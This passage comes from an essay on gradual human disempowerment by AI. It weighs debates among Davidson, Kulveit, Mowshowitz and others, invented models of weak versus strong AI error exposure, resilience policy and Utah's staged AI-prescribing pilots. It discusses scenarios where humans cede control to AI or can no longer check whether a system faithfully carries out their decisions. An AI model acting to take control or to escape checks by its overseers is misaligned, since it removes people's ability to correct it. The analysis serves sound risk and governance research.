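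The chatbot only turns Thom's requests into a form, and a conventional program squeezes ready-made rooms together to match. When Thom gets frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over from the chatbot. The design is so cheap that Thom still makes more money than he would have with a normal firm. His tenants live with the defects because a housing shortage leaves them little choice.

Other industries follow. AI companies discredit the experts who object, and schools and universities replace teachers with chatbots, so fewer and fewer people can correct the machines. Airlines lose planes after the authorities lay off 90% of air traffic controllers. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes a cluster of balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

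In one real case, a freelance translator's client started sending her machine translations to "proofread". They were so bad that fixing them took nearly as long as translating from scratch, but the client paid her the lower rate for proofreading. This is a small example of a machine that does worse work than a person being adopted because it is cheaper for whoever chooses it.

The author considered the scenario very unlikely. It requires better AI than the systems of 2025 and a public far more willing to accept it. People already distrusted technology companies, so the author expected a backlash and new regulations long before the situation became that bad. The story avoids this objection by having a small group of very rich people control politics and the media. The author also thought investors might lose patience with AI.

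The author still finds the story more plausible than the usual accounts of AI catastrophe, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people. It could even be friendly and want the best for everyone. The danger persists as AI improves if people's confidence in it grows faster than its abilities.

The story's author expected AI to progress slowly outside a few areas with plentiful data, but AI has since done mathematics that experts thought was beyond it. It still does less well at open-ended tasks, such as designing a building that suits its site and tenants. The nuclear war at the end of the story is an accident rather than gradual disempowerment. The earlier chapters fit the term better, although the people who lose influence in them lose it largely to Vastum's owners rather than to its machines.

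### Whether everyone loses influence or only most people

Tom Davidson makes much the same point about the hypothesis in general in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue what people want it to, or end with a few people holding most of the power.

His economic argument is that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. In culture, AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money still decide what to pay for. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will imitate those who are doing well instead.

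Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

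Kulveit replied that owning capital helps only while a state protects property, so people without wages would depend on the state more than they do now. A pensioner who loses a pension may starve, unlike a worker who loses their savings but can earn more. He also thinks culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it influences demand as well as supply. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person at the top. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it.

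Another reader objected to that example because English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If AI took power in the same way, it would look much more like the violent takeover that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish from their scenario.

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each leader who accepted would pressure rivals to do the same. Davidson answered that a leader could instead hand control to an AI that represented their interests. He also couldn't see why people could never take back control from AI that wasn't seeking power.

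In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Kulveit and colleagues. He expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers align AI with its users, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power.

The concession weakens one of Davidson's reassurances, that leaders are safe largely because their AI assistants understand the world so well. An assistant without common sense could be completely honest and still fail to see that a reform would leave ministers with nothing to decide. But AI without common sense would also be less able to run an economy or a state, so leaders would have less to fear from it.

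The dispute is less reassuring for most people than it sounds. Davidson agrees that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work has no economic value. He finds the hypothesis much more convincing in a version where most people gradually lose influence while the owners of capital and the people who control AI keep theirs. A welfare claimant who lost influence might not care much whether it had passed to an AI system or to the system's owner.

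### Whether people would take control back

Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. This matters because a temporary loss of influence is much less serious than a lasting one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

People have strong reasons to respond when a system works badly. People challenged both Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings in court, and both governments eventually stopped these practices without any new theory of AI governance.

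In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, and that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike won them rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once.

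These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The Luddites also show that people resist systems that work, since they fought machines that worked well enough to replace them. But factory owners had a strong reason to keep those machines because they worked well.

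Subramanyam Sahoo is much more pessimistic about recovery. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), he assumes that institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and bypass it. Each time they do, they lose some of their ability to deliberate, which makes bypassing people again more tempting. In his simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging a decision, delay this to 25 to 35 years. He proposes that some important decisions require human deliberation even when AI is faster, and that governments protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems.

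Sahoo's dates come from a model without field data. They depend mostly on the assumption that lost capacity leads to more delegation, which destroys more capacity. If public anger over bad decisions led governments to hire staff again, as Jedlička's argument suggests it might, the model's outcome could be quite different.

Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment, an essay that responds to both Sahoo and Kulveit and colleagues, accepts the mechanism but questions the assumption that societies are healthy enough now to notice the problem and correct it. It cites a survey in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. It also cites a study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, which found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

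Literacy is only a rough guide to whether a country can correct its institutions, and the same country has repeatedly forced agencies to abandon faulty software. But if the essay is right, Kulveit and colleagues' first claim is too optimistic. Most people would have less influence to lose than the hypothesis assumes, and would find it harder to regain what they lost.

Systems that work well may be harder to reverse than systems that work badly, because people have little reason to try. Davidson argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. On this view, it matters whether the outcomes are good for people, not who makes the decisions. That is a reasonable position for someone who gets the right pension on time.

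Trouble may come when people want to change what a system does. Suppose a benefits system pays everyone correctly for 20 years, and a newly elected parliament then decides to change who counts as a family. By then the officials who understood the rules have retired, and only the system itself can advise on how to change it. People have lost very little if it carries out the change faithfully, but if it doesn't, parliament may not be able to tell, because nobody else knows how to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem in armed forces, where small losses of control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority.

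## When weaker AI lowers the risk and when it raises it

An institution makes more mistakes if it relies on a bad system, but relying on a good one may leave it with nobody who can correct the system. Whether the concession lowers structural risk depends on which problem is bigger.

### Two worlds

Imagine two worlds that differ only in how well AI handles unusual cases. In one, AI lacks common sense and gets 10% of its decisions wrong, so institutions let it settle only 20% of their cases. In the other, developers have given AI better grounding, perhaps through robot bodies of the kind Bongard wants or through better access to records. That AI gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and institutions let it settle 90% of their cases. (All the figures are invented.)

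Out of every 10,000 decisions, the weak AI makes 2,000 and gets 200 wrong. The strong AI makes 9,000 and gets 180 wrong. The strong AI's error rate is one fifth of the weak AI's, but institutions give it 4.5 times as many decisions, so it makes almost as many mistakes. Better grounding can cut the error rate and still leave people about as exposed to AI's errors as before, because institutions rely on the AI more.

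As the totals are so close, changing one number can reverse the order:

| Change to the example | Errors with weak AI | Errors with strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 |
| Weak AI gets 15% of decisions | 150 | 180 |
| Weak AI gets 40% of decisions | 400 | 180 |
| Strong AI errs 3% of the time | 200 | 270 |
| Staff catch half of weak AI's errors but only a quarter of strong AI's | 100 | 135 |
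| Staff also get 5% of their own decisions wrong | 600 | 230 |

The last row changes the result the most, in favour of strong AI. When human mistakes are included, the world with weak AI is safer only if each mistake by the strong AI does more than about three times as much harm as any other mistake.

That could happen if the strong AI's mistakes come all at once. Suppose 100 institutions share a system that either handles a certain kind of case correctly everywhere or gets it wrong everywhere. Weak AI has a 10% chance of making 20 institutions fail together, while strong AI has a 2% chance of making 90 fail. The average is about two failures either way. But if courts and auditors can deal with only 20 failing institutions at a time, they can deal with every failure the weak AI causes, while the strong AI will occasionally leave 70 institutions without help.

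Strong AI's mistakes may also be harder to undo. If both worlds lost AI for a month, staff could still make 80% of the usual decisions in the world with weak AI, but only 10% in the world with strong AI.

### A hospital that learns quickly

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients can go home. A patient sent home with a serious infection will often return within days, much sicker, and the doctor who readmits them can see what the AI decided. The mistake may be terrible for the patient, but the hospital can spot a pattern within weeks and change how it uses the system. The strong AI is probably the better choice here, because it cuts total errors from 600 to 230 and few of its faults should last long.

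Somebody still has to look at the outcomes, as the case of Epic's sepsis tool showed. Feedback can also be slower in one department than in another. An emergency doctor may learn of a missed infection within days, while a missed adenoma may take years to turn into a cancer.

### A benefits agency that seldom learns

Suppose a million eligible people apply to a benefits agency, and anyone it wrongly refuses applies again every month until the agency pays. The agency assigns each application at random to the AI or a clerk, in the same proportions as before. If the AI wrongly refuses someone once, it refuses them every time it handles their application. Clerks judge each application afresh and get 5% wrong.

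Someone wrongly refused by the weak AI has an 80% chance of getting a clerk the next month and loses about 1.3 months of payments on average. With the strong AI, the chance is only 10% and the average loss is 10.5 months. Including losses from the clerks' mistakes, applicants lose about 69,000 months of payments with weak AI and 195,000 with strong AI, even though the strong AI wrongly refuses far fewer people to begin with.

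This result reverses if the agency sends every repeat application to a clerk. Losses then fall to about 63,000 months with weak AI and 24,000 with strong AI. In practice, ineligible people would also reapply, so the clerks would have more work than the example implies. Even so, how an agency treats people after refusing them can matter more than how good its AI is.

### Trading firms that react to one another

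Trading firms get feedback within seconds, but much of it comes from other firms' reactions. Suppose each mistaken sale lowers the price enough for one other trader to notice. If that trader is an AI system of the same kind, it sells too, and another trader notices that sale in turn. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. When a weak AI does 20% of the trading, each mistake leads to 1.25 sales on average, including the original one, so its 200 mistakes per 10,000 decisions lead to 250 sales. When a strong AI does 90% of the trading, each mistake leads to an average of 10 sales, so its 180 mistakes per 10,000 decisions lead to 1,800.

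If an average of 1.2 traders notice each sale instead of one, chains of sales hardly get longer with weak AI. But with strong AI, each sale now causes an average of 1.08 further sales, so a sell-off can keep growing until traders run out of things to sell or the exchange stops trading.

On an ordinary day the strong AI may well produce a better market, as it did in Ross and colleagues' simulation when the traders had accurate news. Its users need protection against the rare bad day, and a trading halt gives people time to check whether the news was true.

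### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of failures like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators didn't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident however careful its operators are, and he called such accidents "normal."

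One of his examples was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators had bodies, training and common sense, but they didn't know the valve was open. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

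A benefits agency may be complex, but it is loosely coupled. A wrong refusal in one town doesn't cause a wrong refusal in the next town, and the agency can pay people late. Financial markets are tightly coupled, which is why they can fail in an afternoon. AI can make other institutions more tightly coupled by speeding them up. If a clerk takes a week to reply to a request, other people have that week to notice that the request was a mistake.

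Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic and pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Those organisations train constantly and let junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. But this approach depends on having many skilled people on duty, and a world with strong AI would probably have fewer of them.

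### Costly or catastrophic

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that institutional failure is harmful but not catastrophic. Australia eventually stopped Robodebt, and American planes were flying again within hours of the November outage. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of the social harms that AI might worsen, including mass job losses, inequality and the decline of democracy. They think these harms deserve more attention than a machine takeover, and that they could be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

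Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disagrees with the last part. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes over the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

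Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have destroyed people's trust in the news, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story is an existential threat by itself.

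Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread worldwide from one region. This answers only part of the objection. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread quickly, but most governments and economies survived it, and their connections also helped them share research and vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor add that her account still depends largely on attackers, while they worry about ordinary companies pursuing profit. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and says that researchers still need to test models of the process against historical data. An accumulative catastrophe is possible, but her paper gives little reason to think it likely.

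### What would make a failure irreversible

For an institutional failure to cause a collapse that nobody could reverse, several things would probably have to be true together:

- The failure affects something people can't go without for long, such as food, water or power.
- It affects nearly every country, so that there are few outsiders who can help.
- People can't run things by hand, because they have lost the skills, records or equipment.
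- The repair depends on something that has also failed, as when engineers need telephones to restore the power and the telephones need power to work.

Neither Robodebt nor the November outages met any of these conditions, but the first condition may become easier to meet. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

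The third condition depends most on how capable AI is. Where weak AI has led institutions to keep their staff, people can still run most things by hand, which makes an irreversible collapse less likely. Strong AI makes it easier for people to lose the skills to do this, although a strong system that was still working could also help them rebuild.

A failure can also become permanent without a physical collapse if the people it harms lose the power to make anyone fix it. Gradual disempowerment could have this effect.

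### The case for resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience the centre of AI policy. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that risk analysis and precaution work poorly for AI because its dangers are hard to identify before people use it. Liability works better but runs into disputes about what caused the harm. A resilience policy involves preparing to limit the damage from events that nobody predicted.

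Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals should help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. More controversially, they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because this creates single points of failure, and they favour competition, openly available models and more than one regulator. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

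*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly observes that many approaches to AI risk focus on what systems can do and who can use them, and recommends that society also get better at adapting. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still considered resilience the most neglected defence.

### Finding errors and measuring how far they are shared

As AI improves, auditors have to check a larger random sample of decisions against the facts to find a mistake. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor has to check 29 of the weak AI's decisions but 149 of the strong AI's. An agency that buys a better system should therefore increase its audits, though it will probably be tempted to cut them. It should also check extra cases from people in unusual circumstances.

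One institution's audit can't show whether others are making the same mistakes. To find out, a regulator could have experienced staff agree on the right answers to 500 test applications, then send those applications to every lender. If 71 lenders got the same 20 wrong, the regulator would know where a shared failure was likely. Kasirzadeh proposes something broader, a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Measuring mistakes doesn't correct them. Lenders might also adjust their systems to pass the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the applications.

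### More than one way to succeed

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that using different suppliers to reduce shared errors isn't enough. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach many other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. A severe bottleneck can be a problem even if the decision is accurate, because people who fail have few other ways to reach those opportunities.

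Jain and colleagues conclude that a variety of software components, criteria, procedures or decision-makers helps make a system fair only if it gives different kinds of people a real chance. Ten suppliers don't help if they all reject the same applicants. They also imagine a rich society where a single algorithm rewards 99% of people and excludes a different 1% each year, so nobody stays shut out for long even though there is only one decision-maker.

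They add that a single algorithm could spread opportunities more widely by making some of its choices at random. This could work for job interviews, where there are more good candidates than places. It would work poorly for a benefits agency, which should pay everyone who qualifies. Sending repeat applications to a clerk would give those applicants a second chance without turning anyone away at random.

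### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers can also try to make models misjudge different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies the chance that several models all misjudge the same person. If three lenders each train a model on a separate random sample of records, their errors are independent, so all three rarely misjudge the same borrower.

Separate samples require more data, but lenders with only one set of records can split it between them. Under idealised assumptions, two models trained on separate halves can both misjudge the same person less often than one model trained on all the records would. Each model may be less accurate, so splitting the records helps only if the borrower can go to another lender or somebody compares the models and reviews the cases where they differ.

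The lenders could instead train several models on all the records, with different random choices in each training run. This works if the mistake arose by chance during training. The paper proves that in that case, under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

Retraining a model cannot supply facts that its training records lack. Suppose 1 borrower in 10,000 belongs to a group with an unusual but reliable source of income. A random set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on those records may then reject borrowers who belong to it. Collecting 50,000 records reduces the chance to less than 1%.

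Many institutions also start from the same pretrained model and adapt it to their own work. Suppose half the available pretrained models lead to a 20% chance of misjudging a certain borrower and the other half lead to none. If three lenders each pick one at random, the chance that all three misjudge the borrower is 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same one, it is 4 in 1,000, even if they adapt it independently. The method also assumes that the training records contain the right answers. If an agency's old files wrongly treat every deposit as income, all its new models are likely to learn the same mistake.

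### Keeping people who can take over

Keeping trained staff as a fallback makes failures easier to reverse but leads to more errors. In the two-worlds example, moving another 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions from the strong AI to staff adds about 30 errors, because staff get 50 of those decisions wrong, where the AI would have got 20 wrong. The change also lets staff handle 20% of the usual work in an emergency instead of 10%.

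That may be a bad trade-off for a hospital department that can quickly get help from its neighbours, but it looks better for a national agency that has no substitute. To keep their skills, the staff need ordinary cases as well as the strange ones the AI passes on, and they should decide some of them without seeing the AI's answer.

### Staged delegation in Utah

Utah is delegating some prescribing decisions to AI in stages. In autumn 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions for adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The AI can prescribe only approved topical treatments,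 and it doesn't handle severe acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different schedule, in which two doctors review each prescription at first and checks become less frequent later. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and catch every case it is supposed to refuse. Its maker must have malpractice cover for AI or insure itself, and can't broadly disclaim liability in its terms of use. These rules help make premise 2 true, because a system gets more authority only after it has performed well, and its maker bears more of the harm from the system's errors.

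Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test, though. The doctors review prescriptions that the AI has already written, so automation bias could raise the rate of agreement. They may also miss the same problems as the AI if both rely on the same photograph. Acne is a fairly safe condition for testing the AI, because patients can see for themselves whether their skin gets better.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how a requirement based on total cases can leave rare ones barely reviewed. The pilot lets AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Originally, the AI could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so doctors might have seen only five from a group of medicines that made up 2% of the total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance.

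In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. About three months after the launch, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether the AI in the acne pilot also needed federal approval as a medical device.

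A pilot in Utah can also return to an earlier stage. After a serious failure in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must report it within 24 hours, stop the AI from prescribing by itself and have doctors review every prescription again. This is easy with 600 patients, but with 600,000 it would work only if the company had kept enough doctors.
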